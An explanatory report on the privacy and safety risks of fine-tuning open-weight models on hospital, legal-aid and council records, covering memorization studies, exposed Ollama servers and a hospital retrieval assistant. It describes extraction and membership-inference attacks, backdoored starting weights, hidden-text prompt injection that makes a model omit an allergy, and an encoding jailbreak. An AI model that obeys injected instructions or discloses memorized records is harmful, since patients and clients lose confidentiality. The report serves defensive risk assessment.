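# Fine-tuning open-weight models on sensitive records: privacy and safety risks for institutions without machine-learning staff

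## How an institution trains a downloaded model on its records, and who could get them out

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, are available to download. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight language models, which take in text and continue it. A hospital, legal-aid office, school or council can install one on its own computer and train it further on its own files, so that it drafts discharge letters or case summaries much as the staff would. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model before fine-tuning is called the starting model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A common alternative is retrieval, in which a program looks up documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the prompt without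 changing the weights.

If the institution does all this in-house, no outside company receives the records. But the fine-tuned model is a new file made partly from them, so someone who can query or copy it may recover some of their contents.

### Why keep the model in the building

Monument Health, a health organisation in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that finds and summarises medical evidence, after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (6 November 2026) credits the news outlet STAT for the story and adds that the chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections after the block. The article also cites a count of 271 million OpenEvidence queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, which shows that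 clinicians want such tools.

Much of the difficulty is contractual. MaineHealth tells staff in *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, a notice they see on their way to the tool, that it has no business associate agreement with the vendor. That is the contract under which a US health organisation lets an outside company handle protected health information (patient data). If a doctor accepts the vendor's own click-through agreement, that agreement does not cover the employer's data. Pennic (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that OpenEvidence now offers every US health system an institutional agreement with no licence fee. A hospital whose only reason for running its own model is the missing contract should probably consider that agreement first.

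Institutions have other reasons to host their own model, even with a good cloud contract. Privacy law in the United States and Europe has pushed clinical projects towards models that run behind the hospital's own firewall, according to *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*. Some institutions also fear that a cloud company will train its next model on whatever staff type in. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, from a German university hospital, gives this concern as a reason for hosting its own.

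A local model incurs no fee per query, but someone has to buy and run the hardware. The open-weight models in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* also did worse than the commercial GPT-5.3 Chat. In *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports*, a British team working on cancer-scan reports used only models it could train on one consumer graphics card, but still thought most UK hospitals were unlikely to have such a card.

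*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* gives a reason to fine-tune. The models it tested were unreliable on South Asian health records as downloaded, but consistently better after training on records from the same clinical setting. This evidence all comes from medicine. The same reasoning probably applies to legal-aid offices, schools and councils, since they also owe people confidentiality, but that is an inference.

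### One training run, step by step

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a typical run, in which a small model learned to write clinical notes from consultations. The team began with 9,250 pairs of prompts and answers. Each prompt contained an instruction and the dialogue between doctor and patient, and each answer was the reference note for that consultation. A council might pair a resident's complaint with the officer's reply.

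Many institutions remove names, dates, addresses and other identifying details at this stage, but the removal is rarely complete. When Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's widely used Presidio program on medical and legal conversations, it left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked (*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*). *Learning to Diagnose Privately* warns that device numbers, medication names and revealing context can also remain, and may identify someone once an outsider combines them with other data.

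Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model sees everything so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program checks what probability p the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the error, or loss, as −ln p. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. Adding up the losses over an answer r, which follows an instruction i and any earlier context c, yields the quantity that training tries to make small:

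L = −log f(r | c, i)

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. The program works backwards through the model to find which way each trainable weight should move to lower L, then adjusts it slightly in that direction. In the clinical-note run, it combined the errors from 32 pairs before each adjustment, making about 289 adjustments per pass over the data, or epoch. The team ran three epochs. Every 100 adjustments, they measured the loss on pairs kept out of training so that they could keep the version with the lowest loss.

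Training treats a patient's name the same way as a medical fact. Suppose an invented note begins "Mrs Petrosyan, born 4 March 1951, came in with chest pain". After "chest", the starting model may already give "pain" a probability of 0.9, so it has little left to learn. After "Mrs", it may give "Petrosyan" a probability of only 0.001 (treating the surname as a single token). Training pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is 0.999 for the surname and 0.1 for "pain". The model can reduce its loss on the surname a little by learning which surnames are common in the district. It can reduce it further only by making this particular name more likely in this context, and the same is true of the date of birth. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much a single record can change the weights. Differential privacy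 adds a mathematical limit, but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Repetition increases the risk that a model memorizes a record. Fine-tuning uses far less data than a model's original training and often goes over it several times, which leaves a much stronger trace of each example (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that models seldom memorize text that rarely recurs in the training data, and that the risk rises faster than the number of copies. A patient with forty visits, or a family with a thick council file, is in effect a duplicated example. Keeping the version of the model that does best on held-back pairs is good practice, but it is not a privacy measure. Furukawa and Oprea kept that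 version and still recovered personal details from it.

The setting that determines which text the program scores deserves more attention than it gets. The clinical-note team counted the loss only on the answer, so the model was trained to predict names in the note but not names in the dialogue. The British scan project counted it on the prompt, the report and the answer together, which trains the model to predict every name left in the source document.

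### Adapters, and what else sits in the weights

Changing every weight in a model of several billion takes expensive hardware, so a small institution will usually train an adapter instead. The standard kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, write this as

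W = W₀ + α·BA

where α is a fixed number that sets how strongly the addition counts. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the person running the training picks. The count of trainable weights falls from d × k to r × (d + k).

Full training of a 4096 by 4096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many, but a model contains many matrices. The clinical-note run put rank-16 adapters on seven kinds of matrix. If all seven were this size in a model of 32 layers, the adapter would have about 29 million trained weights. A name with a date of birth takes only about thirty characters, so an adapter of that size could still hold personal details. Experiments are needed to show whether adapters leak less in practice.

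QLoRA, which the clinical-note team used, also stores the frozen model at lower precision during training to save memory. With either method, the adapter can be saved in its own file, which the software then applies to the starting model. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), the adapter for a model of 596 million weights took up 40 megabytes. It was trained on medical exam questions, with no patient data. If it had been trained on real records, whatever the model retained of them would have been in a file small enough to fit on a memory stick.

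A downloaded chat model declines some harmful requests, and sometimes admits that it does not know, because its publisher trained it to, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the ones they preferred. These behaviours are stored in the model's weights, and there is normally no separate safety component that later training would leave untouched. The loss in a note-writing run measures how well the model predicts notes and has no term for refusal or honesty, so an adjustment that improves those predictions lowers the loss even if it weakens a refusal. Using an adapter does not automatically prevent this. W₀ stays unchanged on the disk, but the model answers using the sum W₀ + α·BA, and the added part can counteract the publisher's training.

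### Getting records back out

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific content from its training data. Some researchers count only word-for-word copies, while others accept near matches. Extraction means getting memorized training data out of a model, by querying it or by analysing its weights. A failed extraction attempt is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a passage, because a different prompt might still produce it.

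The most direct check is the true-prefix test, which gives the model the real opening of a training record to see whether it continues with the real text. An institution can run this test better than anyone because it has the records. *PII-Scope* (2024) describes the test as an attack, along with a much weaker one called the template attack, in which the attacker knows only a person's name and asks the model to complete a phrase such as "the email address of [name] is". *PII-Compass* (2024) found that hand-written templates recovered phone numbers from a model's original training data less than 0.15% of the time, far below the rate with true prefixes.

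Most real attackers would know something between those extremes. Furukawa and Oprea tested such attackers on a fine-tuned model of seven billion weights. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented identities that the starting model could not have seen, and gave an attacker fifty guesses at each detail. On the medical data, the guesses of an attacker who knew only a name included the right email address 15.9% of the time, against 7.9% for the starting model, which could guess some addresses from the name. An attacker who knew the name and the general format of the records found the right home city 7.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 22.3% after it, nearly the same as an attacker who held the person's actual record with the details blacked out (22.6%). The success rate for dates of birth never passed 2.6%.

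These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the experiment updated all the weights, deliberately placed the details in the scored answers, and let the attacker see token probabilities. The result about format is still a concern for any office that uses standard forms.

Membership inference tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. The answer can be damaging by itself if the data came from an HIV clinic or an eviction-defence service. The method of Ilić and colleagues needs the text of the record and the token probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and the starting model. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, and checks whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct token. If the rises heavily outweigh the falls, the record was probably in the training set. On a small, fully fine-tuned model,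 the test identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

### Who might try

Staff without clearance for the records are the easiest attackers to overlook. A school may restrict its safeguarding files to two people, then fine-tune an assistant on them and open it to every teacher. The file permissions do not carry over into the weights. A colleague also knows the names, the house style and perhaps part of what happened, and so can write a prompt close to the opening of a real record.

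Members of the public who use a chatbot on the institution's website generally know less and see only the text it returns. They can still try names and ask repeatedly, and Xiong and colleagues cite work in which randomly sampling answers nearly doubled the leakage compared with always taking the model's most likely answer. Users can also let the model generate freely and hope it produces real information. They cannot easily tell a real patient from an invented one, however. Limiting queries and withholding token probabilities also make extraction harder.

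Neither measure affects a thief who has the weights. The thief can run the model on a private machine for as long as they like, with nobody logging the prompts. They can also read every probability and download the starting model for comparison. Ilić and colleagues' method requires only this access and a candidate record to test. If the starting model is public, the thief needs to steal only the adapter.

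Anyone the institution gives a copy of the model to has the same technical powers as an intruder, without having to break in. That could be a partner clinic, a contractor, or every visitor to a model-sharing site. Most recipients will have no interest in extracting records, but the institution cannot recall the copies, and better attacks published later will work on them too.

The publisher of the starting model acts before the institution has trained anything. It could ship weights with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on, designed to make the fine-tuned model reveal its training data. An attacker does not need to know a secret to target it, since *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) presents an attack that forces a model to memorize a secret the attacker has never seen. A malicious publisher would still need access to the fine-tuned model, through a public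 chatbot, a released copy or a server that someone left open.

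## Hosting a model on the premises: a university hospital's assistant and servers left open to the internet

Keeping a model in-house protects records only if the institution controls who can reach the machine and what each user can get from it. A university hospital in Brussels built its assistant so that clinicians see only records they are already allowed to open. Internet scans, however, have found thousands of model servers that accept requests from anyone.

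### An assistant inside the records system

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that doctors at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc start from within Epic, the software that holds the hospital's patient records. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, on a server that cost $400,000. The model gets all its information about a patient through retrieval; the hospital did not fine-tune it on patient files.

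When a doctor launches the assistant from a patient's chart, Epic issues a temporary digital pass that limits what the assistant can fetch, based on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the permissions the hospital has set for the assistant. The assistant then builds a prompt that always includes the date, the doctor's name and role, and basic patient data such as age, allergies and medication. It then adds as many as 20 signed documents from the hospital's own record, stopping at 50,000 characters, and can fetch up to ten recent documents that other care providers have shared through the Brussels health network. The model writes its answer from this material, and the screen lists the documents so that the doctor can open and check them.

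The assistant retrieves medical articles from a copy on the hospital's own machines, so a literature search does not send a query to an outside website. The installation is only partly local, however, because the hospital's procedures and guidelines are stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Griot and colleagues state that no patient data leave the hospital network. This requires both the cloud documents and the queries used to search them to be free of patient data, and a question about a guideline can easily contain a patient's details.

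Before launch, the hospital completed a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks. It keeps an audit log of who accessed what, and it records which version of the model produced each answer. A new version must pass tests on medical exam questions and in-house tasks, then a trial with a small group of doctors, before everyone gets it.

The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily, five gave up after trying it, and the group had 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find a specific fact, summarise a record or draft a note. The study measured adoption, so its results don't show whether patients fared better or doctors saved time.

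Users could rate any answer, but few did, especially after the wider launch. Doctors in the pilot rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the wider launch, the hospital received 190 ratings in five months, about one for every five users, covering less than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen, and suggest that hospitals also check random samples of conversations. An office that relies on its staff to report problems with a model will probably receive few reports.

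Complaints were most often about omissions. In one case the assistant missed pathology results because the hospital's system had not indexed them correctly. A doctor can't spot such a gap from the list of consulted documents without already knowing what should be on it.

### What retrieval allows that trained weights do not

With retrieval, a program can check who is asking before it fetches each document. A school could let its assistant fetch safeguarding files only for staff cleared to read them, whereas a fine-tuned model has the same weights for every user. The school could train a separate adapter for each group of staff, but that becomes unmanageable once access differs from file to file.

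Deletion is also much simpler with retrieval. If a legal-aid office has to erase a former client's file, it deletes the file and its entry in the search index, and the next search cannot find either. A fine-tuned model's weights have no such entry, so the dependable remedy is to retrain from the starting model without the file. With an adapter this may take little computing time, but the office must have kept the rest of the training data, and it has to test the new version from scratch. Corrections are simpler too, because a retrieval system picks up an amended diagnosis as soon as someone updates the index, while a fine-tuned model may go on producing the old one.

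Retrieval also leaves a trace of what the program consulted, although the trace shows only what went into the prompt. In the Brussels pilot, the assistant wrote that palliative care was under consideration for a patient, which was not in any of the notes. The doctor confirmed that the team was considering it but had not yet written it down, so the model had apparently guessed right. The doctor could tell that the statement wasn't in the notes because there was a specific set of documents to check. If a fine-tuned model produces such a statement from its weights, the reader has no set of documents to check and cannot easily tell whether it reflects this patient's file, another patient's or general medical knowledge.

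Retrieved documents supply facts, but an office may still need fine-tuning to make a model write in the house style or improve at a task it does badly, and a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. The office can do both, fine-tuning on examples without personal details and retrieving the real records when someone asks a question. Griot and colleagues also plan to fine-tune models for particular domains. If they train on patient records, those records will lose the protections described here.

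### How retrieval can leak

When the permissions a retrieval assistant relies on are too broad, it can show users files they shouldn't see. Many offices have shared folders that staff could open but would never come across, and an assistant that searches everything a user may open will find them in seconds. Saint-Luc reduces this risk by tying what the program fetches to the selected patient.

Logs are easier to forget, but a log of prompts contains a second copy of the retrieved records, often with weaker protection. Griot and colleagues state that nothing persists outside the application's session. Yet their interface shows users their earlier conversations, and the team later used the titles and opening messages of thousands of conversations to sort them by purpose, so some system must be storing this text. Feedback forms collect patient data too. The team had to black out the date of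 a letter and some surgical measurements before publishing the doctors' comments.

Documents can also contain hidden instructions. A language model processes its instructions and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a command that someone has written into a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a letter could include an instruction, in white type on a white page, to leave an allergy out of the summary. Saint-Luc's assistant takes in documents from other care providers, which would give an attacker a way to introduce such an instruction. The potential harm depends on what the assistant can access. If it could read only one patient's records and had no internet connection, it could still write a dangerous summary, but it would have no obvious way to send records to an outsider.

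### When the hardware only fits a small model

Griot and colleagues acknowledge that most hospitals cannot afford their server. They suggest that smaller models running on hardware costing under $50,000 now do about as well at many retrieval and summarising tasks.

A trial at Lausanne University Hospital was less encouraging. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, ran six open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion weights on a server with three graphics cards, using the hospital's French-language records. They did not fine-tune the models, add retrieval or put worked examples in the prompt. In the easiest task, the team inserted two sentences into a discharge letter, one naming a dinosaur Jackson and the other stating that Jackson was purple, then asked the models for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, found the answer 99.6%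 of the time.

For harder searches the team used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's finds that were correct) with recall R (the share of the real items that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When the models searched 400 discharge letters for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, the best scored 0.35, where 1 is a perfect score. In ten neurology cases, clinicians found no model's diagnoses or treatment plans satisfactory, but they were satisfied with the English translations from three of the six models.

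For anyone preparing training data, the most important result is that the six general models were poor at finding identifying details. The best of them scored 0.34. A much smaller model, which labels words instead of writing text and which the hospital had fine-tuned on 3,010 of its own documents, scored 0.94. Five of the six general models scored zero on names. Names are an easy category, so the zeros may partly reflect answers in a format that the scoring program could not match, and a few examples in the prompt might have helped. Even so, an office should not trust an untested small chat model to remove names from its files before training.

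Weak results like these are one reason to consider fine-tuning, and the word-labelling model shows how much it can help with a narrow task. But others had already fine-tuned two of the six chat models for medicine, and those two mostly did worse than the general models they came from. One of them, Meditron3-Phi4, added made-up content in 11 of 20 translations, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi4, the general model it was based on. Xu and colleagues attribute its poor translations to the fine-tuning, which had cut its output length to 1,000 tokens. All six models were well over a year old when the study appeared, and newer small models probably do better.

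### Servers that answer anyone

Small installations often use Ollama or llama.cpp, free programs for running open-weight models on your own computers. Clinical researchers use them too. In *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports*, the team removed identifying details from the reports, then ran a Llama model through Ollama on a secure internal server.

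SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that Ollama by default listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Other software can send it requests without a login, according to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). That is fairly safe while only one machine can reach it. But an office usually wants to share its model between computers, so someone changes a single setting to make Ollama listen on the network. If the machine also has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can use the model. However, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the security company Cyera, describes Ollama as open to the network by default. The difference may come from how people install it, which is a good reason to check the actual machine.

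Other software can also undo a safe default. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that, in one Windows setup, exposed Ollama's interface without a login. A malicious web page could then use a visitor's browser to reach the model and plant lasting instructions in it. This kind of attack can work even against a server that is not on the public internet.

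Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a study for the security company Intruder, suggests how much default settings matter. Nearly a third of the Ollama servers in the study answered requests without a login. Open WebUI, the chat interface on which Saint-Luc built its own screens, normally makes users create an account, and only 24 of more than 12,000 installations were open.

The scans used different methods. Cisco searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, for Ollama's usual port number and name, then sent each server a harmless test question. SentinelLABS worked with the scanning company Censys and counted every address where Ollama appeared over 293 days, while Censys' *Ollama Drama* covered a single day. Marr started from web addresses containing labels such as "ai" and "llm". UpGuard (2025) looked for llama.cpp servers. Cornelißen reports the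 newest count, by the security company Rapid7.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | llama.cpp servers reachable at one time, March 2025 | About 400, of which 117 showed users' prompts |
| Cisco | Ollama servers listed in Shodan, 2025 | 1,139, of which 214 answered with a working model |
| Censys | Ollama servers on one day in 2025 | 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS | Addresses running Ollama at any point in 293 days | 175,108 |
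| Marr | Ollama servers found through web addresses | More than 5,200, of which 1,652 answered without a login |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | Open Ollama servers, 10 November 2026 | 7,675, of which 4,209 showed traces of outsiders |

The 175,108 figure is far higher than the number open at any one time. More than a third of those addresses appeared only once, and a machine whose address changes can be counted twice. The counts in the table were made with methods too different to show a trend. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports steep growth over nine months, but it covers many kinds of AI tools.

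Much of what the researchers could read was trivial. llama.cpp has a debugging page that displays users' prompts, and its documentation strongly advises against enabling it in production. Of the 117 servers where UpGuard could open that page, 50 showed the same stock test question and 44 showed no prompt. UpGuard found no corporate data, but Marr could read chat histories on some other tools. When the Intruder team sent Ollama servers the single word "Hello", some replies suggested that the operators had set up those servers to process medical data. The team did not look further for ethical reasons.

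These scans show that people often expose a model server, whether or not they realise it, but not how many of the servers held sensitive records. The researchers mostly avoided looking, and many of the machines probably belonged to hobbyists, since 56% of SentinelLABS's addresses were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home broadband.

Cisco observed that some of the exposed models appeared to be ones their owners had trained or customised, and that a few had names identifying the owner. An open Ollama server lets outsiders copy models and upload them elsewhere, so a stranger could take an institution's model fine-tuned on case files without breaking in. Outsiders can also change what is on the server. The traces that Rapid7 found included models that outsiders had loaded.

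### What the institution takes on

With a fully local model, no outside provider can keep the prompts, train on them or lose them in a breach. But the institution has to patch the software, manage logins and watch for abuse, work that a provider's staff would otherwise do.

A flaw in Ollama shows how demanding the patching can be. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* showed that an outsider could read users' messages from the server's working memory with three requests and no password. Marr had seen no immediate risk to these messages because Ollama does not store them. The attacker uploads a model file whose stated data size is larger than its actual size. While converting the file, Ollama reads past its end and copies the adjacent memory, which may include other people's prompts, into a new model. The attacker then has Ollama upload that model to a server the attacker chooses.

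*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the developers released a fix on 25 February 2026, but Cyera did not publish the flaw until 5 May. An office that updates only when it hears of a problem would have stayed vulnerable for those ten weeks. NewMaxx also advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updates, because the updater had a serious flaw. In August, eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reported ten more flaws in llama.cpp, which Ollama and several other programs use internally. Someone has to follow such notices and know which of these programs the office runs.

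Access control has to cover the server, the document store and the model files. Saint-Luc could take its permissions from Epic, but a council with files on several shared drives may first have to work out who should see what. Cisco recommends requiring a login to use the model, restricting connections to trusted networks and checking regularly whether the server is visible from outside. A contractor without machine-learning expertise could do much of this, since it is ordinary network security.

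The institution needs logs to investigate misuse, but each one may contain confidential text, so it has to decide who may read them and when to delete them. It has to make the same decisions about backups, which can also undo a deletion. If an office erases a client's file and later restores an old copy of the search index, the file's text may come back. A backup of fine-tuned weights is harder to check, because the office cannot search it for the client's name to find out what the model retained.

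## What a model reproduced after training on 10,000 Yale New Haven patient records

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 real patient records from the Yale New Haven Health System in Connecticut, then ran the true-prefix test on them. After training, the models diagnosed patients more accurately, but they also reproduced passages from the records, including dates, names and places.

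### The task and the training

The team randomly selected 13,000 patients who had been admitted to hospital from a Yale New Haven emergency department between 2014 and 2024. It used only each patient's latest record, training on 10,000 records and keeping the other 3,000 for choosing and testing the model. A real archive would probably carry more risk because it would hold many notes for some patients.

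Li and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion weights each. Llama-3-Instruct is a general chat model, and Med-Llama-3 is a version of Llama 3 with extra training on medical text. Each model received the history of present illness (the doctor's account of what brought the patient in), its date and the relevant laboratory results, and had to produce the list of diagnoses.

They used QLoRA, with the frozen model stored at four bits per weight and an adapter of rank 64. Each adjustment to the adapter used 16 records, so one pass over the data took 625 adjustments. The learning rate, which scales every adjustment, was a twentieth of the one they used to train other models on public exam questions. They stopped training once the loss on held-back records had not improved for two passes in a row, and kept the version with the lowest loss. A hospital that followed standard advice would do much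 the same.

Li and colleagues list their training settings but not which text the model was trained to predict, so it is unclear whether that text included the histories, where most names and dates would appear, or only the lists of diagnoses.

### Better diagnoses and more copied text

A hospital would have good reason to want the trained model, because its suggestions were more accurate. Llama-3-Instruct's first suggestion was correct for 48.6% of the test patients before training and 54.8% afterwards. With three suggestions allowed, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.4%. Some specialties gained more, with reported improvements of 11.0% in cardiology and 12.6% in nephrology.

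To measure the copying, the team gave the model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training record and let it continue, always taking the most likely next token. A record counted as a match if the continuation repeated at least 30 tokens in a row, roughly twenty words, from the real text.

| Opening supplied | Llama-3-Instruct, before training | Llama-3-Instruct, after | Med-Llama-3, before training | Med-Llama-3, after |
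|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

Most of the matching runs were short. When Li and colleagues required 50 identical tokens, Llama-3-Instruct's match rate after training fell to 0.22% with the shortest opening and 5.47% with the longest.

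Stopping training early limited the copying but did not prevent it. The team saved Med-Llama-3 after each of ten passes over the data, and its match rate had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. The loss on held-back records kept falling until the seventh pass, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked. The model at that point had already memorized text, with a match rate of 7.53%. The rate reached 11.61% after the tenth pass. An office could stop before the seventh pass, but its model would be somewhat less accurate.

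### How much of this is memorization?

The starting models had not been trained on the Yale records, yet they matched 7% to 9% of them when given a 500-token opening. Those matches must come from wording that a model can predict or copy from the opening. Such wording is common in medical notes because doctors use templates and paste paragraphs from one note into the next.

Subtracting the starting model's match rate leaves about 21 percentage points for Llama-3-Instruct at 500 tokens. That may still overstate memorization, because a model that has learned Yale's house style can predict Yale's stock phrases even in records it was never trained on. Running the same test on Yale records kept out of training would separate house style from memorization, but the published match rates are for the training set.

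Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured how much of such copying is boilerplate. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in the United States and also counted runs of 30 matching tokens. In one of their tests, 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as a standard line recording that the patient has no chest pain. Of the matching passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes. The Yale proportions could be quite different, but a match rate is not the share of patients whose private information the model revealed.

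### The identifying details

Li and colleagues therefore also searched the copied text for identifying details. They ran a detection program over 10,000 outputs from the trained Llama-3-Instruct, one for each training record, and checked every hit by hand against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. One output can contain several details, so the number of patients affected may be much lower.

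Some of these details may have been in the prompt already. A history often opens with the patient's age, as in the paper's invented example of a 90-year-old woman. If the prompt included the age and the model repeated it, the detector would flag it and the hand check would confirm it. Li and colleagues do not describe excluding such repeats, and these repeats could account for many of the 2,212 dates and ages. The published counts also cover only the trained model, so they don't show how many details the starting model would have repeated or guessed from the same prompts.

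Many of the 901 names probably belong to staff rather than patients, though the study gives no breakdown. Its definition of identifying details includes clinicians' names, and its example of a reproduced name is a doctor who signed a scan report. Models learn such names easily. A radiologist who signs hundreds of reports appears in the training data hundreds of times, whereas each Yale patient contributed a single record. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model for automated privacy-preserving physician letter*, a hospital trained a model on 14,479 of its letters, and the model learned to sign off with the physicians' correct titles.

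The team then read 200 outputs in full, chosen at random from those that scored above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording. Because the sample excluded lower-scoring outputs, the results can't be scaled up to all 10,000. The team found 30 identifying details that the detector had missed and 98 other sensitive items. Of those 98, 32 recorded which relative or other person had supplied the patient's medical history, 29 were laboratory or clinical findings, and 19 concerned histories of abuse, including drug and alcohol use. The rest included medications, hospital names and two family traumas.

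These items are harder to dismiss as boilerplate, although some may also have been in the prompt. They would also matter outside medicine, because a school's safeguarding file or a legal-aid interview consists largely of family relationships, addictions and accounts of who said what.

### Who knows enough to try

An attacker using the Yale method needs the start of a record. Li and colleagues consider 50 tokens, about 35 to 40 words, realistic and treat 500 as a worst case. The colleague who wrote the note, a clinic that received a copy, and anyone holding a page left on a printer all have the first 50 tokens. Match rates are highest with 500 tokens, but an attacker with that much text already has most of a page and the least left to learn.

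Ronaghi and colleagues tested what attackers with less knowledge could extract. Their model was trained in three passes over whole patient histories, which averaged 14 notes per patient. They gave it different sets of facts about a patient and had it write a note. An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age, occupation and number of children, recovered little. On average, 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes. Adding the name and a partial list of medications did not increase the match much.

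The results changed sharply when the attacker had five facts from an appointment reminder: the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice. With these, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one matching run of 30 tokens. The copied text came from an average of 2.81 different notes, so the details of one appointment exposed other parts of the patient's history.

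The team also used a score called AUROC to check whether the notes disclosed sensitive diagnoses. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With the five facts, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To rule out guesswork, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on patients they had left out of training who were similar in age, sex and number of notes. Scores were higher for the patients in the training data, by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. When an attacker had only public facts, the two groups' scores did not differ on average.

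These scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition. For HIV and abortion, that was about a third of outputs, averaged over all the attackers. The experiment used a model without chat training, which just continues text. Chat training might suppress such copying, or it might make the model more likely to answer a direct request. Every patient in the training set had at least one sensitive diagnosis, so the study shows what can leak from a high-risk group, not what an average practice should expect.

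An attacker needs to know the five facts and be able to query the model. A relative who opens an appointment letter usually can't query it, unless the institution has put the model on its website. A billing clerk or receptionist may well have both the facts and a login. At a council, a clerk who books housing appointments but isn't allowed to read the case files might be in the same position. A thief with the weights and a stolen appointment list would also meet both conditions.

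Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul instead put malicious questions to a model trained on the records of 26,434 patients. Their study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Medical Data: Can Safety Be Ensured?*, appeared in the journal NEJM AI. According to Asan Medical Center's *Security Breach Risk Assessment for Large-scale Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), disguising the questions with a character encoding got past the model's safeguards up to 80.8% of the time, and the chance that a response exposed original training data was up to 21.8%. These results suggest that an office should not count on the model to refuse when someone asks for a patient's details.

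### Removing identifying details before training

Li and colleagues left the identifying details in the records to measure what a model would retain. Most hospitals would first run a program to detect those details, which would probably have prevented many of the 3,192 disclosures. Jun (2025), in *Tailored Strategies for Applying Large Language Models in Clinical Settings*, regards keeping patients' details out of the training data as the most fundamental protection.

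The Yale results show why detection programs are not enough by themselves. The detector had an F1 score above 95.6% on a standard test, but still missed those 30 details in 200 outputs. Of the 30, 23 were patients' genders, which US health law does not list among its 18 kinds of identifier. The other seven were five dates or ages and two locations. Even a program that caught 99% of identifying details would leave 2,000 in the training data if 10,000 records contained 20 each.

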